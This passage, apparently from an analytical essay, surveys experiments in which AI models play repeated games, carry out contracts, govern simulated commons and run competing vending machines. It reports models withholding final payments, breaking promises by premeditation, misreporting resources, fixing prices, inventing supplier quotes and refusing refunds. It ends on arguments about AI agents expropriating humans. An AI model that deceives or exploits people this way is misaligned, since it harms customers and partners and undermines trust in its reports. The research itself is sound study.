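| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 0 | 27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 13 | 49 |

All five models cooperated after mutual cooperation, and all but Llama always retaliated after being exploited. They differed most in the round after they exploited the other player. GPT-4o always kept defecting, as GPT-4 had, while Claude always returned to cooperating.

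Claude's strategy, which game theorists call Forgiver, also cooperates after mutual defection. A constant defector therefore earns 5 and 1 points in alternate rounds against it, averaging 3, the same as a cooperator. Since the 5 comes first, any discounting of later rounds makes defection the better choice. If each round has a 1% chance of being the last, constant defection earns an expected 301 points and cooperation 300. If the chance is 50%, defection earns 7.3 and cooperation 6.

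Claude used Forgiver at every stopping probability that Pal and colleagues tried, including 50%. Llama always used grim trigger, which is still just enough to deter defection at 50%. Only GPT-5 and Gemini became less cooperative as the game became more likely to stop. Theory predicts a shift in this direction, but neither model's strategy was an equilibrium.

In 15 tournaments among the five models' strategies, Claude's came first 12 times. A constant defector would have exploited it, but few of its opponents played that way. Its success therefore depended on the other entrants, as tit-for-tat's did in Axelrod's tournaments.

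The models also played full ten-round games against each other and against copies of themselves. When told to expect at least ten rounds, all the models cooperated throughout. When told to expect exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game but never earlier. The other four still cooperated to the end, passing up a gain for which nobody could have punished them.

### Instructions, stakes and languages

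In Pal and colleagues' experiment, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o switched to almost constant defection when the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" was added to the prompt. This exploitative strategy would lose them points against each other. GPT-5 and Llama kept to strategies that could sustain cooperation. The added sentence did not change the incentives, because the prompt already told the models that their reward was their total number of points. When the added sentence was "Be a saint", four of the five models cooperated unconditionally.

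Larger numbers in the prompt can also change behaviour. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, ran 1,800 ten-round games with three older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. Players tried to keep their penalties low. Each received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected, while a lone defector received 0 and the other player 10. They multiplied all penalties by 0.1, 1 or 10, which does not change any best reply.

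All three models cooperated least when the penalties were smallest. A classifier labelled about 49% of GPT-4o's games as constant defection with the smallest penalties and 21% with the largest, while Mistral Large barely changed. Huynh and colleagues attribute the rise in cooperation to safety training and to human-like patterns of reasoning in the training text, but their evidence doesn't isolate either cause. The prompts also assigned each player a cooperative or selfish personality, and stakes accounted for only about 2.5% of the variation in strategy. A model loses nothing when its penalty rises from 2 to 20, so the experiment only measures how it responds to a number in a prompt.

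The rate of constant defection also varied with the prompt's language. It made up 22% of the classified play in English and 30% in Arabic, although native speakers had checked that the translations were equivalent.

### More cooperation than Nash equilibrium predicts

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, studied games in which agents choose a number instead of cooperating or defecting. In one, two agents running on Google's Gemini Pro each choose a quantity, and each unit earns its owner 15 minus the two agents' combined quantity. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, both choose 5 and earn 25 each. If both choose 3.75, they earn about 28.1 each. The agents started at 5. One cut its quantity in round two, the other followed, and by round five both had reached 3.75.

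The researchers then forced one agent to raise its quantity to 5.625, its best reply to 3.75, which increases its profit by about 3.5 for one round. The other agent responded by raising its quantity to 5. It returned to 3.75 after the researchers made the defector cut its quantity to 2.5. Even one round of retaliation can deter a patient opponent. A defector that went straight back to 3.75 while the other chose 5 would lose about 4.7, so defecting is unprofitable if the discount factor δ is above 0.75.

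Agents responded to the approaching end by cooperating less. In another run, an agent raised its quantity to 4.5 in round nine and 5.25 in round ten. Backward induction predicts a quantity of 5 from the start, so these agents cooperated more than selfish players with perfect foresight would.

The prompts explain some of this cooperation. When Yao and colleagues told Gemini to maximise its profit in the current round only, it moved to the Nash equilibrium. When they told it to maximise its total over many rounds without further advice, it changed its moves slowly, and the outcome depended on its random first choice. In a related bidding game, the prompt for cooperative play explained how everybody could gain by bidding less, and recommended matching low bids and punishing anyone who exploited them. Following such a prompt shows that an agent can carry out a retaliatory strategy, but not that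 it would choose one unprompted.

If the agents are firms selling to customers, a cartel would also choose the lower quantities. As with the pricing algorithms, cooperation between the agents can then exploit the customers, who are not players in the game.

### Breaking a contract after delivery

Contracts test exploitation more directly, because one side can accept what it was promised and then refuse to pay. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) simulated an eleven-week catering contract. The customer pays in odd-numbered weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients and delivers dishes in even-numbered weeks. In most versions, ingredient prices vary and some ingredients spoil or fail to arrive. Neither side can go to court, get a refund or renegotiate. The customer's score is its unspent money plus the value of the dishes it receives,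 and the caterer's score is its profit. Each model was prompted to maximise its own score.

Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol first negotiated contracts with each other. About 15% of the agreements left at least one side no better off than having no contract, and the models rarely specified what would happen after a shortfall unless the prompt suggested it. To separate poor bargaining from broken promises, Sajja and colleagues then gave the models 180 ready-made contracts to carry out.

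Each model faced three kinds of programmed opponent. A conditional complier keeps to the contract until the model breaks it, then stops paying or delivering for good, much like grim trigger. An unconditional complier keeps to the contract whatever the model does. An exploiter never pays or delivers. The table shows average scores against conditional compliers and how often each player broke the contract first. The last two rows show results for programs that played in place of a model.

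| | Customer's score | Contracts broken first by customer | Caterer's score | Contracts broken first by caterer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 347 | 27% | 54 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 356 | 44% | 41 | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 366 | 90% | 55 | 29% |
| Conditional complier | 344 | 0% | 49 | 3% |
| Exploiter | 200 | 100% | 56 | 100% |

#### The final payment

GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most as a customer, about 6% more than the program that honoured its contracts. It broke 90% of its contracts without provocation, usually by withholding the final payment. The last delivery comes in week ten and the last payment in week eleven, so the caterer has no way to respond. Before any breach by the caterer, GPT-5.6 Sol complied on 83% of its turns, the same rate as a customer who makes five out of six payments.

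This is a last-round effect. A customer who never pays scores only 200, because the caterer delivers nothing. Retaliation therefore made early breaches unprofitable and left only the last payment unprotected. The programmed caterer doesn't anticipate the missing payment. One that did might skip the last delivery, and cooperation could then break down round by round, from the last to the first. If the final payment came earlier, the caterer would be tempted to breach instead, since it would have all the money before the last delivery.

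Some caterers also stopped delivering when they had too little left to lose by stopping. In one case, Claude Opus 5 delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients, then deliberately broke the contract.

#### An exploitative strategy that the models left unused

As caterers, the models exploited less than they profitably could have. Against conditional compliers, a caterer who took the first payment and delivered nothing averaged 56, while one who honoured the contract earned 49, though chance could explain the difference. Against unconditional compliers, who keep paying, delivering nothing earned 145, while the most successful model earned 64. Against an exploiter, delivering nothing earned zero, the most any caterer could earn.

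Delivering nothing did at least as well on average as the models' actual play against all three kinds of customer, so a caterer didn't need to know which kind it faced. Even so, the models made most of their deliveries. They may have been reluctant to cheat so openly, or expected larger losses from retaliation than these contracts could impose. The scores don't show which explanation is right.

The models retaliated in 89.5% to 100% of the games in which the other side broke the contract first. GPT-5.6 Sol immediately stopped delivering to an exploitative customer, but Claude Opus 5 lost an average of about 20 before it stopped.

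#### Were the breaches deliberate?

A caterer can break a contract without trying to exploit anyone, for example by ordering too few tomatoes to make a delivery. Sajja and colleagues therefore had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, classify each model's first unprovoked breach as deliberate, a planning failure or a misreading of the contract. Claude read the reasoning that the breaching model wrote that week and the record of payments and deliveries.

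Averaged across the three models, 93.6% of the customers' classified breaches were deliberate, compared with 55.6% of the caterers'. The caterers' share varied widely by model, with 89% for Claude Opus 5 and 28% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Gemini's breaches as a caterer came mostly from bad planning, and it earned less than the program that honoured its contracts.

These labels are preliminary because Claude Opus 5.5 assigned them in a single pass, and a model's written reasoning may not reveal what produced its choice. Sajja and colleagues also left out 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 162 breaches as a customer because they had no usable reasoning. The timing of the missed payments is stronger evidence than the labels, since a customer who has paid five times is unlikely to miss only the last payment by accident.

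The difficulty of the contracts doesn't explain the breaches either. In the versions with random prices and losses, the models broke contracts about as often when a careful caterer had a 95% chance of fulfilling them as when the chance was 55%.

#### A warning about future business

Sajja and colleagues tested two one-sentence additions to the prompt. In one, they told the model to avoid breaking the contract unprovoked. In the other, they told it that the game was repeated and that a breach might lose it future contracts with the same partner. These additions reduced unprovoked breaches to between 2.8% and 13.1%. With both in place, customers' scores fell towards the score of the program that honoured its contracts, and caterers' scores fell well below it.

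The models played no further contracts, so the mention of future losses alone changed what they did. This suggests that they take retaliation into account. But a model might comply only because a warning about breaches also hints at how its user wants it to behave.

The researchers also rewrote one of the catering games as a hotel-cleaning contract with amounts a hundred times larger, and as an AI-hosting contract with amounts a thousand times larger. Across all opponents and both roles, Claude Opus 5 broke 32% of the catering contracts without provocation, 44% of the cleaning contracts and 57% of the hosting contracts. Huynh and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger numbers bring more cooperation. Since the story and the amounts changed together, either could be responsible for the rise.

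### Promises and private plans

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined when models decide to break their promises, using groups of five models that played ten rounds. In each round, every model wrote a private plan, announced its move to the group, and then chose its actual move after seeing all the announcements. It was free to choose a different move from the one it had announced. The researchers counted a broken promise as premeditated if the private plan named a different move from the announcement.

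GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 each played six games. In the conditions with the most broken promises, more than 90% of those broken promises were premeditated. But no model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude broke none of its promises in a game where everyone's reward depends on the least effort that anyone makes, but broke 62% in a game where one player has to volunteer to take a loss for the group. GPT-5.2's rate of broken promises ranged from 15% to 97%.

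A model's rate of broken promises can't measure exploitation by itself, because breaking a promise doesn't always hurt the other players. In the diner's dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill, so each is tempted to order the expensive meal. Both GPT-5.2 and Llama broke almost all their promises in this game. GPT-5.2 ordered the expensive meal, and each player earned 2.00, the Nash equilibrium payoff. Llama announced the expensive meal but ordered the cheap one, so its lies hurt nobody, and each player earned 2.99.

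*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) gives a clearer example from a game in which three agents fish from one lake. GPT-5-nano announced that it would take one fish, then took five, the maximum. In its written reasoning, the model calculated that the lake would survive if the others took none, and didn't mention its promise.

In a public goods game, GPT-5.2 and Claude broke 97% to 100% of their promises in the first round, before they could have learned anything from the other players. By the end of the game or shortly before it, both broke fewer than 10%, while Llama's rate stayed above 80%. The fall is consistent with a response to lost trust, but the two models could also have kept more of their promises by promising less rather than contributing more.

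When Shi and colleagues mixed models from different companies, some models treated announcements as commitments and others ignored them. The resulting payoff gaps reached 5.00 points and lasted from the first round to the tenth. The losing models could see all past moves and payoffs, but their responses didn't close the gaps in that time.

### Punishment and free riding

Few experiments give language models a separate option to punish. Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes added one to the donor game in a study for AAMAS 2025, a conference on AI agents. In this game, one agent decides how much to give another, which receives twice that amount. The donor can't expect repayment from the recipient, but later partners can see how it has behaved and may give it less. After each generation, the most successful agents survived and new agents could learn from their strategies.

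Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative over the generations and earned more than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. When agents could also spend some of their own resources to reduce another's, only the Claude groups benefited. Punishment also affects human groups differently, raising contributions in Boston but not in Athens. Results varied between runs with the same model, so knowing which model a group uses isn't enough to predict whether it will cooperate.

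Better reasoning doesn't guarantee more cooperation. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had models play public goods games and choose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and a group without those options. Some conventional models kept their contributions high. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering, often contributed little and relied on what others contributed.

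The reasoning models may have correctly calculated the immediate gain from free riding, but they still did badly over the whole game if their free riding led others to stop contributing. A model can therefore reason well enough to find an exploitative strategy but not well enough to foresee its consequences. GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came closer to doing both, since they mostly cooperated until the end of the game and then exploited the other players when nobody could punish them.

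### Memory, manners or foresight?

A model that cooperates may be repeating advice it has read. Calling the moves L and R only partly removes this problem, because the model may still recognize the textbook prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A more informative test changes the game so that the familiar advice is wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 failed this test when it used the Forgiver strategy in a game with a 50% chance of stopping after each round.

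Pal and colleagues also tested a less familiar problem, in which they asked for moves that depended on the last two rounds. Three of the five models still produced stable, fully cooperative strategies, so they weren't limited to the best-known ones. The catering contracts are less like textbook problems, although the models' training data certainly included text about unpaid invoices.

Cooperation may also come from training that teaches models to be polite and fair. If so, models might cooperate even when other players cannot retaliate.

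| Change to the game | If the model weighs retaliation | If the model has learned good manners |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt identifies the last round | It defects in that round | It still cooperates |
| The opponent can't respond | It exploits the opponent | It still cooperates |
| Future dealings become more likely | It defects less | Its behaviour stays the same |
| The story changes but the payoffs don't | Its behaviour stays the same | Its behaviour may change |

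By the first of these tests, only GPT-5 among the five models in Pal and colleagues' experiment weighed retaliation. But the other four may have failed to notice that the last round was different, which researchers can check by asking a model separately which move would earn the most. A model that answers correctly and still cooperates is knowingly passing up a gain.

Models' trained reluctance to exploit others can also be easy to remove. All five models switched to constant or nearly constant defection when one sentence in the prompt told them to exploit the other agent. Such reluctance offers little protection against a user who wants an agent to exploit others. Constant defection is a poor way to exploit players who retaliate, so the models seem to have acted out a selfish role instead of working out what would earn the most.

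The contracting experiment comes closest to separating these explanations, but its warning about future business included no probability. A better test would tell customers the exact chance of one more contract, which the caterer would refuse after a breach, without telling them how to behave. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 22 points more than a customer that honoured its contracts, while one more honoured contract would be worth about 144 points more than no contract. A customer that cares only about its score should therefore withhold the last payment if the chance of another contract is below about 16%, and pay if it is above that. If a model's breaches fell sharply near that probability in every version of the story, good manners would be an unlikely explanation.

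## Simulated economies in which AI agents meet taxes, laws and rivals

In the catering contracts, each model had one partner and rules it couldn't change. Simulated economies let AI agents earn incomes over many periods, and some also let them elect a ruler, write laws or email their competitors. This gives the agents more ways to exploit others and gives some victims more ways to retaliate.

### Shifting income to avoid tax

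Stephan Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce built an early example, the AI Economist, between 2020 and 2022. Its agents gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for money. Like the pricing algorithms, they learned by reinforcement learning, as did a planner that set income tax rates and shared the revenue equally among the agents. The agents couldn't hide income, but some lowered their tax by earning a lot in one tax period and little in the next.

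Alternating saves tax only if the rate falls at some point as income rises. Suppose a worker earns 100 over two years and can choose when to earn it. The table compares the tax under progressive rates (10% on the first 50 of each year's income and 40% on the rest) with the tax when the two rates are swapped.

| Income in each year | Total tax, 10% then 40% | Total tax, 40% then 10% |
|---|---|---|
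| 50 and 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 100 and 0 | 25 | 25 |

Under progressive rates, alternating between high and low incomes raises the worker's tax from 10 to 25, so a steady income is better. If the order of the rates is reversed, alternating cuts the tax from 40 to 25. The AI Economist's planner chose a mixture, with lower rates on some high incomes than on the incomes just below them, which made this kind of avoidance possible.

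The planner trained alongside the agents and could respond to avoidance by changing the rates, so its final schedule already allowed for their behaviour. Avoidance benefited the agents who used it, but Zheng and colleagues reported that the planner's combined score for equality and output was still 16% higher than under a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez.

### Majorities that elect the tax planner

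*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces the learning algorithms with prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. Each worker has a written biography and a skill level drawn from American income data. One worker, for example, is a 32-year-old founder who resents high taxes. Workers choose their hours, and their income is their skill level multiplied by their hours. The planner can change each tax rate by up to 20 percentage points a year, and all revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares.

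Without elections, the planner did fairly well. It aimed to raise the workers' total wellbeing, with extra weight on those with low incomes. Using the seven American tax brackets, it raised this measure by 93% compared with the federal rates. The researchers then searched for better rates near its solution and raised the gain to 114%.

In the version with elections, workers vote at the end of each tax year, after the candidates publish their reasoning and a proposed tax schedule. One candidate proposed lower rates on middle incomes, paid for by raising the rate on incomes above $1 million by two percentage points. It reasoned that founders would support the plan and that teachers wouldn't object.

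Karten and colleagues describe two runs with elections. In the first, two of the three workers repeatedly elected each other as planner and kept their own wellbeing at about 8,000 on the researchers' scale, while the third worker's was about 25% lower. Everyone faces the same tax schedule, so a pair like this can take from the third worker only by raising rates in brackets where that worker earns more. If the third worker pays an extra 30 in tax, for example, each of the three workers receives 10 as a rebate.

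The third worker could respond by working less, which would shrink the revenue, or by offering one of the pair a better deal, since any two votes win. The pair stayed in power anyway and seems to have benefited from exploitation. But the workers may also have differed in skill, which could produce a gap in wellbeing under any tax. A comparison with the same three workers under fixed tax rates would show how much the elections contributed to the gap.

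The second run had a hundred workers. No group held on to power, and the planner changed almost every year. Welfare rose under good schedules and drifted under poor ones. A majority of two is easier to hold together than a majority of fifty-one, so the three-worker result may not apply to larger societies.

### Laws that remove a member later

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents write the laws themselves, as short computer programs that take effect automatically. Five agents running on the same model fish a shared lake for up to twelve rounds. The remaining fish double each round, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs 7 units of fish a round, and one that can't cover this from its catch and savings is permanently eliminated.

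After each harvest, the agents discuss and propose laws. Software tests every proposal on a copy of the current state, and voters see a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects. A law that wins a majority runs in every later round until the agents repeal it.

Rehm compared lakes of different sizes. At a capacity of 100, the lake can yield 50 units a round, more than the 35 that five agents need. In the harshest version, capacity falls to 56 and the yield to 28, enough for only four agents. At least one must then leave or starve, unless the agents have saved enough beforehand.

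#### Taxes, limits and badly written laws

Nearly half of the 2,171 proposals in the main experiment set catch limits, and another 30% concerned welfare. In one run with extended reasoning, agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 enacted a progressive tax and payments to members who were short of fish. Agents could not evade such a tax because the program took the money directly from their accounts, but they could vote against it or repeal it.

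Some laws didn't work as described. One was supposed to top up poor members' accounts but didn't take the money from the treasury. The software cancels any law that creates resources from nothing, so the payment would have failed whenever somebody needed it. The law passed its test because nobody was poor at the time. Another was described as choosing who would leave by "fair lottery", but its code selected members by how long they had been active.

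In the full lake, self-government raised the share of runs that lasted twelve rounds without starvation from 52.5% to 75%. This gain wasn't statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons. In the harshest lake, the share rose only from 0% to 2.5%.

#### Voting for an exile that hasn't happened yet

Agents often proposed removing members but rarely agreed to it. When voters could see from the test who would be removed, only 1.6% of these laws passed. The rate was 7.1% when removal depended on a condition that the lake hadn't yet met, so the list of immediate effects showed nobody leaving.

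Agents based on Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 122B model enacted one such law. The preview listed all five members as active, each with a catch limit of 7, and all five voted for the law. Two rounds later, four of them were out of the game. Across all the experiments, agents enacted 66 deferred exile laws, 24 of them in runs where a member was later removed.

To test whether deferral itself made the difference, Rehm took one law from a run and varied only its timing and its effect on the agent it selected. Eight models then voted on each version.

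| Effect on the selected agent | Approval if immediate, with the agent named | Approval if deferred, with nobody named |
|---|---|---|
| Removes it from the game | 8.3% | 54.7% |
| Lets it catch enough to survive | 60.1% | 63.0% |

Most voters understood the deferred law. Two-thirds mentioned the removal when they explained their vote. When Rehm replaced the summary with the full program, 80% mentioned it, and approval of the deferred removal fell from 74% to 35%. That was still far above the 4% who approved an immediate removal under the same conditions.

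A voter can sensibly prefer the deferred version because its condition may never be met. Self-protection also played a large part. Approval fell by 39 percentage points when the ballot named the voter as the future victim, but by only about 5.5 when it named another agent. Agents also turned against bills they had written themselves. In the experiments without extended reasoning, they voted for their own exile laws in the harshest lake 66% of the time when the preview named only others, but 19% of the time when it named the agent voting.

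#### Did exile pay?

In the full lake, removing a member is exploitation, because all five could live there. The label fits less well in the harshest lake, where cooperation alone can't feed everyone. An exiled agent can't fish, vote or punish anybody, so it can resist only before the law passes, as members often did. In the main experiment's harshest lake, agents voted only 6% of the time for bills that would remove them. Those who would have stayed voted for these bills only 18% of the time, though they stood to gain.

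Early removals seem to have helped the survivors. All seven runs in which the first removal came in the opening three rounds reached the end without starvation, compared with one of the six in which it came much later. Rehm cautions that healthier groups may simply act sooner.

Two separate changes to the harshest lake each raised the share of runs that lasted without starvation to 27.5%, or eleven out of forty. When the models could reason at length before acting, all eleven successful groups had removed members. When the group instead started with 100 units to share in its treasury, agents almost stopped proposing exile, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members.

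### A ruler whom nobody can punish

Exiling an agent from Rehm's lake required a majority, but a ruler may be able to act without anyone's consent. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adapts a 2011 experiment that James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker ran with people. Four copies of a model share a pool that starts at $120. Three of them choose first and can take up to $30 each. The fourth sees their choices before taking its share. If it is a "boss", it can also take at most $30, and if it is a "king", it can take everything that remains.

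Each agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everybody leaves. The remainder then doubles, up to $120, but the pool collapses for good if less than $12 is left. The game lasts at most twelve rounds, and the agents know how many remain.

If nobody takes anything, each of the four agents earns 30 a round. If only the king takes and he seizes the whole $120 pool, he earns 40 once and nothing afterwards. If he takes $60 instead, he earns 20 from what he takes and 15 from the remainder, and the pool grows back to $120. He can therefore earn 35 every round, while each of the others earns 15. A patient king does best by taking $60 each round until the last, when he seizes everything, like a ruler who collects taxes until he expects to lose power.

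The table shows how many of five runs lasted all twelve rounds. In the last column, the king can also give the others a false figure for the size of the pool before they choose.

| Model | Four equals | Boss | King | King who can misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
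| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most kings took too much too soon. With a king, GPT-4o-mini's groups collapsed in the first round and earned 42 in total, compared with 1,032 for four equals. GPT-5's groups earned 185 with a king and 925 without one. Exploitation left the GPT-5 king worse off too, because even if he had kept all 185, an equal member averaged 231.

GPT-5 did better as a boss. Borah reports each group's total earnings and how evenly its members shared them. If the three workers earned the same amount, these figures imply that the boss earned about 294 and each worker about 216. The boss earned about 63 more than it would have as an equal, and each worker earned about 15 less. The $30 limit seems to have made exploitation profitable by stopping the boss from destroying the pool.

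In the runs that lasted, the kings played by GPT-4o and o3 took little until the final round and then took a large share, which is again the last-round effect. Their subjects couldn't punish them in any round, but before the final round the kings would have lost future income if they had ruined the pool.

The subjects could not talk to each other or impose a penalty. They could retaliate only by taking more for themselves, which hurts everyone, including the subjects. Many did take more, though not all of them can have been retaliating. With o4-mini, subjects exceeded a sustainable share in every round, starting before they had seen the king act. So some groups would have been in trouble even under a restrained king.

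Across the six models in the table, kings who could misreport the pool gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. Kings from five of the six models mostly understated the pool, which encourages subjects to take less. This could have preserved the pool if the kings had also held back. GPT-4o's kings misreported in every round, yet their groups survived less often than when its kings could not misreport.

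The collapses don't seem to be caused by the models misunderstanding the game. In a separate test, the models chose between seizing as much as possible at once and a sustainable strategy that would earn more over several rounds, and each answered correctly at least 92% of the time. The word "king" doesn't explain the behaviour either, since replacing the role names with neutral labels made almost no difference for the two models Borah checked.

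### Rival vending machines

The commons games are short and have payoffs that fit in a formula. Vending-Bench, from the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs, is more like running a business. A model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It orders stock, bargains with suppliers, sets prices and answers complaints. Its score is its final bank balance. According to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the model's instructions are to do "whatever it takes" to maximise that balance.

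In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, each agent has its own vending machine at the same location, according to Futurism. The agents can email each other, trade goods and send money. TechFeed reports that they know their rivals are AIs but not which model runs which machine, because the agents go by human names.

Arena balances aren't comparable with scores from the single-player version, which Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists as averages over five runs. Claude Opus 5's record of $11,182 is a single-player score, set without AI rivals.

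#### Cartels

Claude World recounts that Claude Opus 4.6 organised its three Arena rivals into a cartel in early 2026. Radio Royal's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3. Opus 4.6 cooperated with its rivals on little besides price. It raised its Kit Kat price by 75% when a rival ran short, and Futurism reports that it directed competitors to expensive suppliers.

As with the pricing algorithms, cooperation between sellers exploits their customers, who can respond only by buying less. Customers therefore benefit when a cartel breaks up.

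In the Arena round of July 2026, all the agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, according to a TechCrunch account quoted in Reece (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol then cut its own price to $2.14.

Whether such a betrayal is profitable depends on how long the agreement has left to run and how rivals respond. Suppose three sellers share 90 customers a week. At $2.15, each sells 30 bottles and earns $19.50. If every customer goes to the cheapest machine, a seller who charges $2.14 earns $57.60 instead, a gain of $38.10. If the others find out after a week and a price war then eliminates all profits, that seller loses $19.50 in every later week. Breaking the agreement is therefore profitable with two weeks left, counting the week of the undercutting, but not with three. A seller who expects its rivals to forgive, or not to notice,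 can profit from breaking it much earlier.

#### Broken truces and unpaid refunds

Opus 5 broke far more agreements than its rivals in the July round, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. The balances come from TechFeed. Kimi K3 is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| Model | Truces broken, all runs | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | About $7,400 |
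| Claude Opus 5 | 11 | About $7,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | About $3,200 |

The agent that broke the most truces came second and the one that broke the fewest came last, so the ranking doesn't show whether breaking truces helped or hurt. The number of breaches also doesn't show how rivals responded to each one. To learn whether retaliation made a breach unprofitable, researchers would have to compare the agent's sales before and after the breach.

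Opus 5 also paid far less in refunds than Sol, $8.54 over six Arena runs compared with $655. This saved it about $108 a run relative to Sol, much less than the roughly $400 by which it lost. Refusing refunds may still have raised its balance slightly, depending on whether Andon Labs programmed unhappy customers to return.

In an earlier round, too, the winner treated customers and suppliers honestly. GPT-5.5 earned more than Claude Opus 4.7, even though it refunded every customer who received a faulty item and quoted real prices when it bargained. Opus 4.7 paid no refunds and invented quotes from competing suppliers. But GPT-5.5 also joined price cartels, so it overcharged customers in general even though it was honest with those who complained.

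TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. It later moved towards similar arrangements anyway, including proposals to divide up products or set minimum prices. Days earlier, Anthropic had described Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models, according to TechFeed. That description could be accurate, because a model can deceive less often on average and still do so when a prompt rewards only profit.

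### Restraint and the fear of being caught

Results from two other Claude models offer some evidence about why an agent avoids exploitative strategies. Opus 4.8 formed fewer cartels and earned less than its predecessors, and Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour that earlier models had shown. Andon Labs' social media summary, *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), described the model as "Scared of getting caught".

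Opus 4.8's lower earnings may come partly from weaker abilities rather than entirely from fear. It also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, a test of spatial reasoning in which a model has nothing to gain by cheating. Calling the model "scared" is an interpretation, since a model that writes about being caught may be weighing the chance of a penalty or repeating a familiar reason for obeying the law.

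Fable 5, a later Claude model, was less restrained. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to form cartels, a gap this large would still arise by chance about one time in ten. In an Arena round with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. It had more opportunities because it sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, but a larger share of its emails also concerned coordination.

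Fable 5 also reportedly skipped a refund because the run was nearly over. If that was its real reason, it had been paying refunds to avoid trouble later in the run. GPT-5.6 Sol did much the same when it withheld the final payment in the catering contracts. However, a single skipped refund is weak evidence, because an agent may have many reasons for skipping it and mention only the most convenient one.

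Researchers could run a better test by telling some agents that the year ends next week and others that it ends in six months, then giving both groups the same complaints. If agents give refunds only when months remain, the threat of consequences is the more likely explanation. Researchers could also vary whether anybody audits the agents' emails. This would separate the threat of retaliation by rivals and customers from the threat of retaliation by the people who supervise the model, who can shut it down or retrain it.

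### Agents that recognise a simulation

Some models realise that the business is simulated. Manthorpe (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Opus 4.6 did. Such a model knows that no customer loses real money and no court will punish a cartel, so it may exploit others more than it would in a real shop. It could also exploit them less if it expects its developers to read the transcript.

The prompt also affects how agents behave. An agent told to do whatever it takes for profit may fix prices because it is following orders. In Rehm's harshest lake, 34% of agents voted for their own removal when the ballot contained no advice. That rose to 91% when the ballot included a note praising sacrifice for the community and promising that it would bring communal survival, and fell to 2.5% when the note told agents to put their own survival first.

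The notes had a different effect on votes to remove someone else. Across all three lakes, the self-interest note raised approval from 50% to 63%. Telling voters that the victim would not survive for long lowered approval by 10 percentage points. A note requiring a documented violation and a prior warning lowered it by 28 points, even though no one enforced these rules.

Andon Labs could run the same kind of comparison by asking Arena agents to earn an honest profit. If the agents still formed cartels just as often, the instruction to do whatever it takes would be a poor explanation for the cartels.

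Small samples make differences between models hard to interpret. Borah ran each game five times per model, and the LLM Economist's example of majority exploitation comes from a single run. Models also differed in Emergence World, a simulation from May 2026, but it had few runs, so chance is hard to rule out. Rehm's replayed ballots are more informative because each model voted on the same law about sixty times. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the deferred exile all 60 times, while GPT-5.4 Nano approved it once.

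## Would AI agents expropriate humans? The arguments and their historical cases

The kings in Borah's games could take only what remained in one small pool. Future AI agents may do nearly all the economy's work and own land, companies and data centres, while humans live on income from what they already own. Several writers have asked whether such agents would have a reason to leave human property alone if they could seize it against little resistance.

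In a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that humans should worry less about whether robots share their values than about whether humans and robots live under the same law. He compared humans in a robot economy to people choosing a country to retire in, who have few skills to offer and mainly need the locals to respect their property. If robots use the same law to keep the peace among themselves, they have their own reason to uphold it.

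### The argument for restraint

Guive Assadi, who works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers, turns this idea into an argument about retaliation.

1. The law lets AIs with lasting goals earn wages, make contracts and own property, so they have something to lose.
2. A complex economy needs secure property, because people who expect to lose what they make stop working and investing.
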